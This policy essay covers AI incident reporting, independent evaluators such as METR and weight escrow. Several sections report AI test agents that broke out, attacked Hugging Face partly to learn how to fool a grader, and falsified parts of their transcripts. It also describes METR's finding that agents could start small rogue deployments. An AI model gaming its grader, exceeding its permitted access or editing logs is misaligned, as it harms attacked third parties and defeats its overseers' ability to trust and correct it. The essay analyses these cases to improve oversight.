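Three days after OpenAI's first statement, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) described growing calls for a fuller account. By 29 July, Hugging Face had published an in-depth report, while OpenAI had offered seven bullet points (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

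Public pressure of this kind does some good. Once they knew that test agents had escaped, other companies could check their own systems and customers could replace their passwords. Without that pressure, OpenAI might also have disclosed less in its later technical report. It included embarrassing details, such as the decision on 27 June to let the test continue, and acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

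But a company that has to publish within 30 days will involve its lawyers on the first day. SAFE gives no legal protection to members that report. TinyFish's *Flight Recorders Without Immunity* quotes the draft's statement that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", and points out that a plaintiff's lawyer could demand the records members preserve. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies want to share. They may, but they were reacting to a draft and didn't yet have an accident to report.

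Another Nvidia executive, Justin Boitano, compared the software that runs an agent to a flight recorder because it can monitor everything the agent does. Aviation keeps its flight recorders, which investigators use after an accident, separate from its confidential reports. People submit those reports to NASA voluntarily, and NASA destroys the originals. SAFE would combine voluntary reports with complete logs, which would help engineers but give a company's lawyers good reason to object.

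OpenAI's investigation shows how companies already limit this risk. Experts including the security firm CrowdStrike were retained to assist the company's outside lawyers. American companies often hire investigators through lawyers because doing so can help keep the findings out of court. A company may therefore be unable to share its frankest analysis of an accident without weakening that protection. CrowdStrike, which helped draft SAFE, presumably knows this problem well.

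Suppose a developer has a near miss that no outsider knows about. If reporting it creates a 2% chance of a $200 million legal loss, the expected cost of reporting is $4 million. The developer can read other members' reports whether or not it files its own, so it keeps quiet. If the law reduced that chance to 0.2%, the expected cost would fall to $400,000. The exchange might then get the report by letting members read others' reports only if they file their own.

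American medicine has a precedent for such a law. Since 2005, hospitals have been able to send their analyses of medical errors to patient safety organisations, and courts generally can't force them to hand those analyses over. Patients' medical records remain available to anyone who sues. A similar rule for AI could leave logs and basic facts open to courts, and protect only what engineers write for the exchange about why the failure happened. Companies would try to label awkward facts as analysis, so the law would have to distinguish the two carefully.

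SAFE's deadlines could follow the same division. The public needs to know quickly what happened, who is affected and what they should do, and a company can usually establish this in days. Finding the causes takes longer, and early explanations are often wrong. On 16 July, Hugging Face could describe the attack in detail but could not say whose model was behind it. A duty to publish causes within 30 days would encourage companies to settle on a safe explanation early and defend it afterwards.

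## Joint testing through independent evaluators

A developer can report only the failures it recognises. In May 2026, OpenAI's staff saw agents using a message board but did not understand what it meant. Outside testers might catch failures that insiders miss. Developers have now tried testing each other's models, letting one outside body test everyone's, and relying on a government institute.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

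In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's models, in what OpenAI (2025) called a "first-of-its-kind joint evaluation". Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both ran the tests through the APIs that developers normally pay to use, and neither shared its model weights or training methods. Each company relaxed some of the filters around its own models to keep them from interrupting the tests.

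OpenAI asked factual questions that the models had to answer from memory. The Claude models declined up to 70% of them, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes. Claude was good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but did worse on some jailbreaks. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic put the models into simulated dilemmas and found o3 better aligned than Claude Opus 4. Anthropic also found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 too willing to help with dangerous requests. Each company published some results that favoured its competitor, which is modest evidence that both tested honestly.

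Anthropic argued that sharing what they learn helps developers because nobody can think of every useful scenario alone. But the two companies risked little, since the models were already public, and it is still awkward to have a competitor test your models. That same summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's engineers had broken terms against using it to build competing products. Anthropic said it would keep access open for safety tests, and an OpenAI co-founder said the dispute was unrelated to the joint exercise.

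The number of tests also grows quickly when developers test one another. Two developers need two tests, but five need 20, each with its own contract. A shared evaluator would need only five, one for each developer. A company that expects a competitor to test it soon also has a reason to soften its own report on that competitor.

### One evaluator for four companies

METR is an American nonprofit that studies whether AI developers could lose control of their most advanced systems. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. They also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.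 METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start small rogue deployments, but could not make these deployments highly robust against attempts to stop them.

METR first wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what non-public information METR could publish. METR wrote the public report itself, and no company had the right to approve it. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits in response.

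The companies kept other protections. Any of them could have left the pilot silently before approving its material. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It acknowledges leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Readers therefore cannot tell which of the four companies had the weakest controls, or whether a fifth joined and then withdrew.

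METR is funded mainly by donations. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, or donations made at their direction, but it accepts large amounts of free computing from the companies whose models it studies. Its donors include Britain's AI Security Institute, and it earns a small part of its income from a technical contract with the European AI Office, so it is not entirely separate from government testing.

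This policy removes the most obvious reason to please a developer, but a developer can still withdraw the free computing it provides. METR used about $400,000 worth on a single investigation in the summer of 2026. A charity could pay for that computing itself if its donors were willing, but they couldn't replace access to a model that only the developer has.

### Six days inside OpenAI

That investigation concerned the break-in at Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. OpenAI did not pay them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and thought, and on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents posted.

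METR found from the transcripts that the agents in the attack seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored, whereas OpenAI's technical report described them as looking for the test answers. Each agent had to break into a program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in worked. Some agents had unintentionally received impossible tasks. Together the agents worked out how to generate the flags without breaking in, but they expected a grader to read their transcripts and disqualify them. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, partly to learn how to fool that grader, though OpenAI had apparently never built such a check.

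Removing the impossible tasks probably would have helped prevent the incident, but restricting access to the answers would not have helped much, since these agents could already produce them. METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, so investigators of a future incident should not rely on logs that the agents can edit.

OpenAI limited the inquiry to 26 June to 13 July and excluded earlier incidents during training, the later break-in to its own systems, its response and its planned repairs. METR quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning in its private report, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes it.

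The first visit was supposed to be the only one, but OpenAI invited the team back twice after METR raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data. On the third visit, the investigators learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of the agents' project, was an agent's name. They had too much text to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

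The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation should also examine whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's repairs would remove the cause. That could take weeks or months. In six days, METR established what the agents did and much of their reasoning, but not which part of their training had made them so persistent.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

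Five weeks after METR published its findings, news broke that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) relayed reports on 2 October that some material might have gone to an outside safety organisation. On 9 October OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and called this a breach of trust.

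The researchers dispute that account. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, Korbak said OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job and said the company gave him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. The three wrote in a letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

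OpenAI has not said publicly what information it thinks the researchers mishandled, so outsiders can't judge who is right. A company that invites an evaluator in can still have good grounds to dismiss an employee who shares information with that evaluator outside the agreed scope, but it can also use a vague confidentiality rule against an employee who was too candid.

Either way, the case is likely to make other employees more careful. Evaluators learn a lot from talking to engineers, who know which files matter and which official explanations are incomplete. In their letter, the researchers say that communications about their dismissal had already discouraged open disagreement. Developers could reduce the uncertainty by naming the employees who may speak to an evaluator, listing the subjects they may discuss, and promising not to punish anyone who stays within the list. Evaluators also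 need a confidential way to hear employees' concerns about subjects outside the list.

METR continued to work with OpenAI after the dispute. In mid-November, OpenAI named METR as one of four new embedded assessors, which are outside evaluators with access inside the company under an agreed scope.

### The access terms of late 2026

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Six METR staff would work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI published its terms a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

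| | METR at Anthropic | Embedded assessors at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Scope | Access similar to an employee's | A scope agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Timing | METR publishes its own risk assessments | OpenAI can request delays |

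These terms improve on earlier ones. Five days after Anthropic's announcement, METR published a review it had agreed to earlier, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The review disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole document. The reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report. Anthropic redacted nothing, but readers had to take that on trust.

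OpenAI's earlier arrangements focused on testing models. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025), for example, that outside testers had received early versions of o3 as well as the launch candidates. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a similar assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage. OpenAI published that model's safety document on 9 July 2026. Agents had set up the main message board the evening before, and GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models in the experiments. Testing one model at a time is unlikely to reveal what hundreds of agents will do together inside a company, which is a good reason to place assessors there.

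According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to the assessment for eleven weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic had the right to require "narrow" redactions, but METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

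Anthropic explained that the redactions aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a legitimate aim, and METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing. The announcement prevented Anthropic from suppressing those conclusions, but Anthropic could still hide much of the support for them, so a reader who doubts the estimate cannot check most of the reasoning behind it.

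*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) had warned about this in September. Ajeya Cotra worked on METR's OpenAI investigation but was writing in a personal capacity. She argues that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, so it is too early to talk of "auditing" companies against a standard. Researchers can develop such methods only if they can see and criticise one another's evidence. Financial auditors can keep a company's books confidential because they apply rules that others know, but an AI evaluator that withholds its evidence asks others to trust its judgement as well as its honesty.

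### Pay and staff movement

METR takes no fee from either company. OpenAI says it offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. That last condition helps, but an assessor may still want a second contract.

Anthropic says an evaluator should not hold shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. This does not cover cases where a developer holds shares in the evaluator. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, sells tools for examining the inner workings of models, and in a 2025 funding round it took money from Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor. The stake was small, and there is no sign that Goodfire has misused anything. But Scale's customers acted without proof of a leak, and OpenAI would be sensible to keep Goodfire's staff away from its most valuable methods.

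People also move between evaluators and developers. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. Korbak worked for Britain's AI Security Institute and Balesni for Apollo Research when they co-wrote a 2025 paper on monitoring the reasoning of AI models. Both later joined OpenAI. This movement gives evaluators staff who know how developers work, but an assessor who hopes for a job at a developer may write more kindly about it.

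SE Gyges (2026) goes much further in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and concludes that it is not. The essay quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has.

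The last objection is the most important. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot ask its examiner to leave. METR's strongest sanction is to embarrass Anthropic by announcing that it has lost access. The social ties seem a smaller problem in a field this young, since the people who understand frontier models mostly know one another. Evaluators could at least keep close friends and former partners of a developer's staff from evaluating that developer.

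### What happens when one evaluator knows everyone's secrets

METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Suppose one of its researchers learns while working at one developer that an unusual training step stops agents from cheating on tests. Two months later, at a competitor, she asks whether anyone has tried something similar. She hasn't copied any files and may not remember where the idea came from, but her question could save the competitor months of work.

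METR (2026) warns its staff against confirming that they *don't* have access to a model, because declining to comment on another occasion could then suggest that they do. It gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating that model can see its answers. Staff practise responding to awkward questions and keep a log of slips. They also watch for meeting titles that show up on room-booking screens and for bets on prediction markets about subjects they have inside knowledge of.

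Separate teams reduce the danger further. If an evaluator has four clients and its 24 researchers all read everything, 24 people know every client's secrets. With four teams of six, only six people know each client's secrets, and none of them knows a competitor's. The evaluator then loses some of the benefit of working with several companies, because nobody can see when two of them have made the same mistake. To limit this loss, it could let two senior people compare short summaries, much as a clean team does in a merger. Teams could also write their interview questions before visiting any company and ask every company the same ones, so that the questions reveal nothing about the previous client.

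Evaluators are also targets for attackers. In March 2026, an attacker stole a METR access key for public models and used about $600,000 worth of free credits over three weeks before METR traced the problem. In May, other attackers searched its systems for weaknesses. METR (2026) reports that around that time it discovered it had accidentally put some sensitive model data in a database that outsiders could have reached through a bug, though it believes nobody did. METR has since hired a security lead and separated its public services from its internal ones. It deserves credit for publishing an account that its clients might use against it. Still, a small charity will find it hard to match the security of the companies whose secrets it holds.

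Depending on developers for access can also lead evaluators to soften their reports. METR admits that while investigating the Hugging Face attack, it knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. It says this affected its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

Small omissions can make an evaluator's clean reports much less reassuring to readers, even when nothing in those reports is false. Suppose 20 of 100 models have a serious flaw, and a good evaluator finds 16 of them. If it reports all 16, then 84 models get a clean report and 4 of those, or about 5%, are flawed. If it reports only 8, then 92 models get a clean report and 12 of those, or about 13%, are flawed.

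METR's record suggests that its reports have not become that soft. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An evaluator mainly concerned with keeping its access would have left out the point about the threshold. Still, METR can publish only what it notices and chooses to mention, so readers cannot know how many criticisms it dropped.

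### What government institutes can share

Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. They don't need developers' money, and they can consult government specialists on subjects such as nuclear weapons, where private testers may not be legally allowed to know enough to write the test questions.

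Both governments can tell a developer what they found in its own model. In 2025, CAISI found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate its user on other websites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day of CAISI's report.

The institutes can work together when the developer agrees. The two countries signed a partnership in April 2024, and that autumn both institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. They gave Anthropic their findings before publishing a joint report. They later did the same with OpenAI's o1. Joint testing lets each institute check the other's methods and lets the developer negotiate access once instead of twice.

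The American and British institutes have much less freedom to pass one developer's secrets to another than to share their own tools. An American official who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. Both countries' freedom-of-information laws generally let agencies withhold confidential commercial information. Britain's institute has published Inspect, its software for running tests, for anyone to use. It could also warn every developer about a type of attack without saying whose model it first worked on.

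A criminal penalty makes a government tester's promise of secrecy more credible than that of most charities. But Ball's concern about other agencies seeing the files remains, especially for a foreign developer. Government institutes' priorities also change with politics. The Trump administration renamed the American institute in June 2025, removing "safety" from its name. In April 2026, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that the institute was about to get a new director. Government institutes look best suited to tests that need classified knowledge. For attacks that several companies need to defend against together, a private evaluator with better publication rights seems more useful.

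### How joint red-teaming could work

Suppose three developers, A, B and C, want an evaluator to find out whether their agents can escape from a sandbox.

1. **Agree on the scope.** All three sign the same terms, which state the question, the models, the dates and what the evaluator may publish. Each may declare some systems off limits, but the public report will list them. Lawyers remove launch dates and other commercial plans from the material.
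2. **Choose the testers.** The evaluator assigns a separate team to each developer. Staff declare their shareholdings, close relationships and job applications. A coordinator sees each team's findings but not the developers' training methods.
3. **Secure the test.** An outside security firm tries to break out of the sandbox first. Someone is always on duty with the power to stop the test, and every access key has a spending limit, which would have cut short the theft from METR.
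4. **Rehearse on a public model.** The developers watch and object to any faulty tasks before there are results to argue about. This is also the time to remove tasks that are impossible.
5. **Attack each model separately.** The teams save their records where the agents can't edit them.
6. **Try each attack on the other models.** If the evaluator finds twelve attacks on A's model, and five also work on B's and three on C's, it tells B about five and C about three. Neither learns about the other attacks or where the evaluator found the ones it receives.
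7. **Allow time for repairs.** Each developer gets a private report and 45 days, as under CERT/CC's rules, or less if criminals are already using an attack. The evaluator then tests the repairs.
8. **Settle the redactions.** A developer marks the passages it wants removed and gives a reason for each. An independent referee decides within a week. Nobody can remove the evaluator's conclusions, a statement of how far they depend on hidden evidence, or the name of a developer that withdrew.
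9. **Publish all three results on the same day.** The report describes the types of attack but leaves out working prompts. It says whether each model met a standard that the developers accepted at the start.

Step 6 avoids Arrow's problem because the evaluator finds the attacks itself, so the developers have nothing to trade. A must agree in advance that the evaluator may reuse attacks found on A's model, since A might otherwise claim them as its own confidential information.

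Developers will probably object most to naming companies that withdraw, since METR offered to let companies leave unannounced to get four of them into its pilot. A first round could keep that option and publish only the number of companies that left. Once customers or insurers expect to see a result, companies will have enough to lose by leaving that the evaluator can insist on naming those that do.

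Fees are another likely source of conflict. The developers could pay into a fund before the test begins, in amounts that don't depend on the findings, and let an independent trustee hire the evaluator. METR's policy would prevent it from accepting the money, so it would have to persuade donors to pay or leave this work to others. The fund should also buy the computing at the normal price, because a developer supplying free credits could refuse to provide more halfway through a test.

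## Placing model weights in escrow

An escrow agent might hold a model for years without running it, while an evaluator needs one for a few weeks. As of early December 2026, no frontier developer has announced an escrow arrangement for its weights. Most of the evidence about escrow comes from software companies, which have used it since the 1980s.

### How software escrow works

Suppose a hospital plans its shifts with software from a small supplier. If the supplier went bankrupt, the hospital would need the source code, the version that programmers write and edit, to repair the software. The supplier won't hand over the source code, because anyone who has it can copy the product. The two therefore sign a contract with an escrow agent, which stores the code and gives it to the hospital only under agreed conditions.

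Escrow London's *SaaS Escrow Single Beneficiary Agreement Template* (2021) covers software that runs on a supplier's cloud account. The supplier has 20 business days to deposit the code, the account's passwords, instructions for rebuilding the product and the names of the people who understand it, and must deposit a fresh copy after each release. The supplier keeps ownership of the material, and the agent may not use it for other purposes.

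Either side can order a test of the deposit. A basic test checks that the files open and contain no viruses. In a full test, the agent rebuilds the program from the deposit and runs it. Escode, one of the largest escrow agents, offers full tests. Under Escrow London's terms, a supplier whose deposit fails must pay for the test and make a new deposit within 30 days.

The law firm Morgan Lewis (2014) says the release conditions are often the most contentious part of the negotiations. Suppliers want a short list, such as bankruptcy and failure to maintain the software. Customers may also ask for the code if the supplier is bought by a competitor, loses key engineers or has less than a set amount of cash, according to SCL's *Investing in business continuity* (2003). Escrow London's template lists insolvency, closure and serious support failures that the supplier doesn't fix within ten business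 days. It also covers a sale of the software to a company that won't offer similar protection.

To get the code, a hospital officer sends the agent a sworn statement of what has happened. The agent emails a copy to the supplier, which has ten business days to object. If the supplier doesn't object, the agent releases the code within another ten business days. Otherwise, the agent keeps the code until the two sides agree or an arbitrator, whom the loser pays, decides from written evidence whether a release condition existed.

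Escode's *IDG research* explains that the escrow agent generally waits for someone else to settle a dispute, though customers sometimes expect it to decide who is right. A supplier whose contact details are out of date may miss a release request, and the code then goes to the customer by default. This default is reasonable when a small supplier has vanished, but with frontier weights, a thief who forged the required statement and controlled one email account could wait ten days and collect the model. An escrow contract for weights should treat silence as a refusal and require an arbitrator to approve every release.

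### Incomplete deposits and rare releases

Iron Mountain's *Results of CIO Survey Demonstrate Importance of Technology Escrow Verification* (2009) reported that 66% of deposits were incomplete and 92% needed more input from programmers. Iron Mountain sold escrow and testing at the time. A page on Escode's site gives Iron Mountain's figure as over 76%, and an Iron Mountain product profile says 80–90%. Jordaan's *10 things to know about software escrow*, written for the escrow company Codekeeper, says almost all the deposits the company tests fail at first.

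All these companies earn money from testing, and their figures vary too much to rely on any one of them. The faults they describe are still believable. For example, programmers can easily forget to deposit a tool that is already on their own computers.

Escrow agents rarely release the code they hold. NCC Group, a British agent, told Out-Law News (2010) that it had released code no more than about 50 times a year from 8,000 agreements, or about 0.6%. Releases rose by 150% in the recession of 2009, to about 125, or 1.6%, if the earlier figure was 50. *Source Code Escrow* (Mezrich, 2001) cites the rarity of releases as a reason to doubt that customers need escrow, but customers can also use the threat of release to get better support, which the number of releases doesn't measure. A stronger objection to escrow is that if two-thirds of deposits are incomplete, most customers who receive untested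 code will find something missing.

Escrow agents can also fail or be sold. When World Escrow became insolvent in 2024, Escode took over its customers. TDR Capital (2026), a private equity firm, reports that it then bought Escode, which had more than 9,000 customers, from NCC Group in May 2026. An AI developer would want the right to withdraw its weights before a sale like that.

### Four uses for a deposit of weights

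| Purpose | Who would benefit | What would trigger release | Who would get access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continuity | Customers who depend on the model | The developer fails or stops offering it | A replacement company that can host it |
| Evidence | Victims, investigators and a wrongly accused developer | A serious incident, plus an order from a court or an agreed investigator | The investigators |
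| Later research | Safety researchers and historians | A set time after retirement, plus approval of the project | Researchers on controlled machines |
| Outside approval | The public, and developers worried about a rival's reckless launch | Custodians agree that the model meets safety conditions | The developer itself |

Escrowing weights for continuity, to keep a system supported if its developer fails, is the use closest to ordinary software escrow. The collapse of Second Sight in 2020 left hundreds of blind patients with failing retinal implants that nobody supported. In response, *Guaranteeing Agency in the Age of Neural Prosthetics* (2026) proposes compulsory escrow of the code and weights behind essential neural implants. Commercial escrow agents have started to offer something similar, and Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow?* advertises a service that covers weights, prompts and settings.

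Bankruptcy is harder to plan for with AI than with ordinary software. Morgan Lewis (2026) points out that a company's AI may combine its own code with data, weights and services from other firms, which makes it hard to determine what the bankrupt company owned. An escrow agent could end up holding something the developer had no right to deposit.

Most customers couldn't run a frontier model if they received one. Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer can no longer monitor that copy, revoke access to it or update its safeguards, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. The escrow agent should therefore release the weights to one company that can serve all the developer's former customers.

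After an accident, investigators may need the exact version of the model involved, which the developer may have changed or deleted. The deposit would have to include the model's instructions, tools and filters as well as its weights. In the Hugging Face break-in, for example, the agents were partly reacting to impossible tasks, and nobody could have discovered that from the weights.

Investigators would also need evidence that the stored model is the one customers used. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) suggests that a cloud company could compare the hash of a registered model with the hash of the weights a developer deploys. The method doesn't work if the developer uses its own hardware.

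For research, the nearest thing to escrow is Anthropic's promise, in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic wants researchers to be able to compare old models with new ones, and notes that some users are attached to particular models. It also hopes to reduce the bad behaviour that some models have shown in tests when facing replacement and, most speculatively, mentions the models' own welfare. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other labs.

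Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes how the company retired the model in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users. This isn't escrow, because Anthropic names no outside custodian. Its minimum commitment also lasts only as long as the company does, and customers would most need someone else to have a copy if the company ceased to exist.

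### Another copy to steal

The main objection to weight escrow is that every extra copy gives thieves another target. Developers already promise in their safety policies to protect the weights of more dangerous models against increasingly sophisticated attackers, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. If the developer's copy and the escrow copy each have a 1% chance of theft in a year, the second copy nearly doubles the total risk, to about 2%. If the weights are worth $5 billion, that adds roughly $50 million a year in expected losses, while storage might cost a few hundred dollars.

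Waiting until a model retires reduces its commercial value to a thief, but the model may still be dangerous. In *On model weight preservation*, Haggstrom imagines a developer discovering after release that its model is extremely good at designing biological weapons. Keeping the weights might then be unacceptably reckless, because an outsider could steal them or an AI could copy them out. He thinks this scenario is plausible enough that Anthropic shouldn't have promised to keep its models' weights.

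*Model weight preservation* finds this concern fairly compelling and argues that a promise with safety exceptions would be more credible than an absolute one. This seems right, but the developer shouldn't decide alone when an exception applies. A company whose model had just caused an accident would have a strong incentive to declare the model too dangerous to keep. An outsider should have to approve the deletion after checking that investigators have what they need.

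### Splitting the key among five custodians

A developer can reduce the risk of theft by encrypting the weights and dividing the decryption key among several custodians. Using a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key can be divided so that any three of five custodians can rebuild it, but any two together learn nothing about it.

Suppose the key is 7. The developer picks two random numbers, 2 and 1, and writes the formula 7 + 2x + 1x². The first custodian gets the value at x = 1, which is 10. The others get the values at 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 15, 22, 31 and 42. Any three of these values fit only one formula of this type, so any three custodians can recover the 7. For example, the first three calculate 3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7. If only the first two cooperate, every possible third value gives them a different key, and they can't tell which is right. Real systems keep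 only remainders, as in private set intersection, so the size of a piece gives no clue either.

If each custodian has an independent 5% chance of compromise, the chance that thieves get at least three pieces is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

Custodians can also lose their pieces. With a separate 5% chance of loss for each, the options compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Chance that thieves get the key | Chance that nobody can rebuild it |
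| --- | --- | --- |
| One custodian | 5% | 5% |
| Five custodians, all needed | 0.00003% | 23% |
| Five custodians, any three needed | 0.12% | 0.12% |

These figures assume that the custodians' risks are independent. If all five use the same software, a 1% chance that someone finds a flaw that opens every copy would raise the chance of theft from 0.12% to about 1.1%. If all five are also in one country, a single government could order them to surrender their pieces. Another 2% chance of that would bring the total to about 3.1%, which isn't much better than using one custodian. A sensible rule would let no more than two custodians share a country, an owner, a cloud company or a security product.

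Somebody also has to guard the encrypted file, because a thief who copies it can wait for a way to break the encryption. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 show that encryption can become less secure over time.

When three custodians combine their pieces of a key, the whole key exists on one computer, and its operator could copy it. OPAQUE, which sells secure-enclave software, has released an open standard that sends a decryption key only to hardware that meets the owner's conditions. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the public demonstration uses invented hardware evidence, though OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on real machines. The standard can't detect an attacker who has extracted a signing key from a chip.

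*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) splits the model instead of the key. Each participant holds only part of the model, and the weights keep changing so that parts copied at different times don't fit together. This could help companies run a model jointly, but it is less suited to an archive meant to stay untouched for years. More generally, according to *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (2025), it is still unclear which assumptions are needed for schemes that release protected weights to keep them secret.

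### Proving that a developer still has the file

A developer can avoid making another copy of the weights by periodically proving that it still has the originals. Cryptographers call this a proof of retrievability, and a simple version works like a spot check.

1. The developer encrypts the archived model, divides the file into a million blocks and publishes one fingerprint calculated from all of them.
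2. Every three months, a random number that nobody could have predicted selects 300 blocks.
3. The developer publishes those blocks, with the hashes that connect them to the fingerprint. Anyone can check them, but the encryption hides the weights.

A developer that had lost 1% of the blocks would fail a check of 300 randomly chosen blocks about 95% of the time (its chance of passing is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%). Smaller losses could escape notice, so practical systems add spare data that can repair them. Anthropic could use such a system to let outsiders check its promise to keep old models.

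The proof shows that the developer has a particular file, but the file could be full of zeros. An auditor would have to watch the developer encrypt the real weights, run the model on some test prompts and compare its answers with the public product's. Later, the auditor would need to check that the developer still has the decryption key, because the file is useless without it. The auditor could do all of this on the developer's premises, without taking a copy.

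Proof of retention suits evidence and research while the developer is still in business, but not continuity, because the only copy may disappear with the company or end up with its creditors. A developer could also prove every quarter that it has a model and still refuse to let anyone study it, so a contract or law would have to specify who gets access and when.

### Locking a model until outsiders approve

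Ordinary escrow can't stop a developer from releasing a model, because the developer keeps a working copy. Model locking would take that copy out of its sole control. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes it in a plan for building the ability to pause AI training worldwide. Chips would encrypt the weights during training, so the developer could train and test the model but not deploy it or move it elsewhere until an outside body supplied the key. The system could require several parties to authorise release together, much as with a split key.

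Locking the weights would also make them useless to a thief without the key. But it needs new chip designs, and Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate that the research would take one to five years. They also acknowledge that locking doesn't prevent a developer from misusing a model internally. OpenAI was testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and a locking system would still allow tests.

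Custodians who can block a launch have a lot of power over the developer. If a model would earn $10 billion a year, each day of delay costs about $27 million. A competitor with influence over three of the five custodians could impose that cost on purpose. Written safety criteria and a right of appeal would help, but a deadline for the custodians' decision is hard to design, because by doing nothing they could release a dangerous model if it unlocks automatically, or block a safe one if it stays locked.

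### Lessons from the Clipper chip

The Clinton administration tried to make key escrow routine. In April 1993 it announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while the government kept a spare key to every chip. The government would split each key between NIST and a part of the Treasury, and police with legal authority could obtain both halves. The split gave callers some protection against one corrupt official, but both custodians belonged to the same government.

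The encryption method was classified, so outsiders couldn't examine it freely. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way around the escrow. Each call carried a field that police needed to find the right key, and a 16-bit checksum was supposed to stop users from tampering with it. A random forgery would pass about once in 65,536 attempts, so a computer could find one by trial and error. The user could then keep the strong encryption without giving police the information they needed to find the key. Anyone designing weight escrow should publish the release system and pay outsiders to attack it before storing anything valuable.

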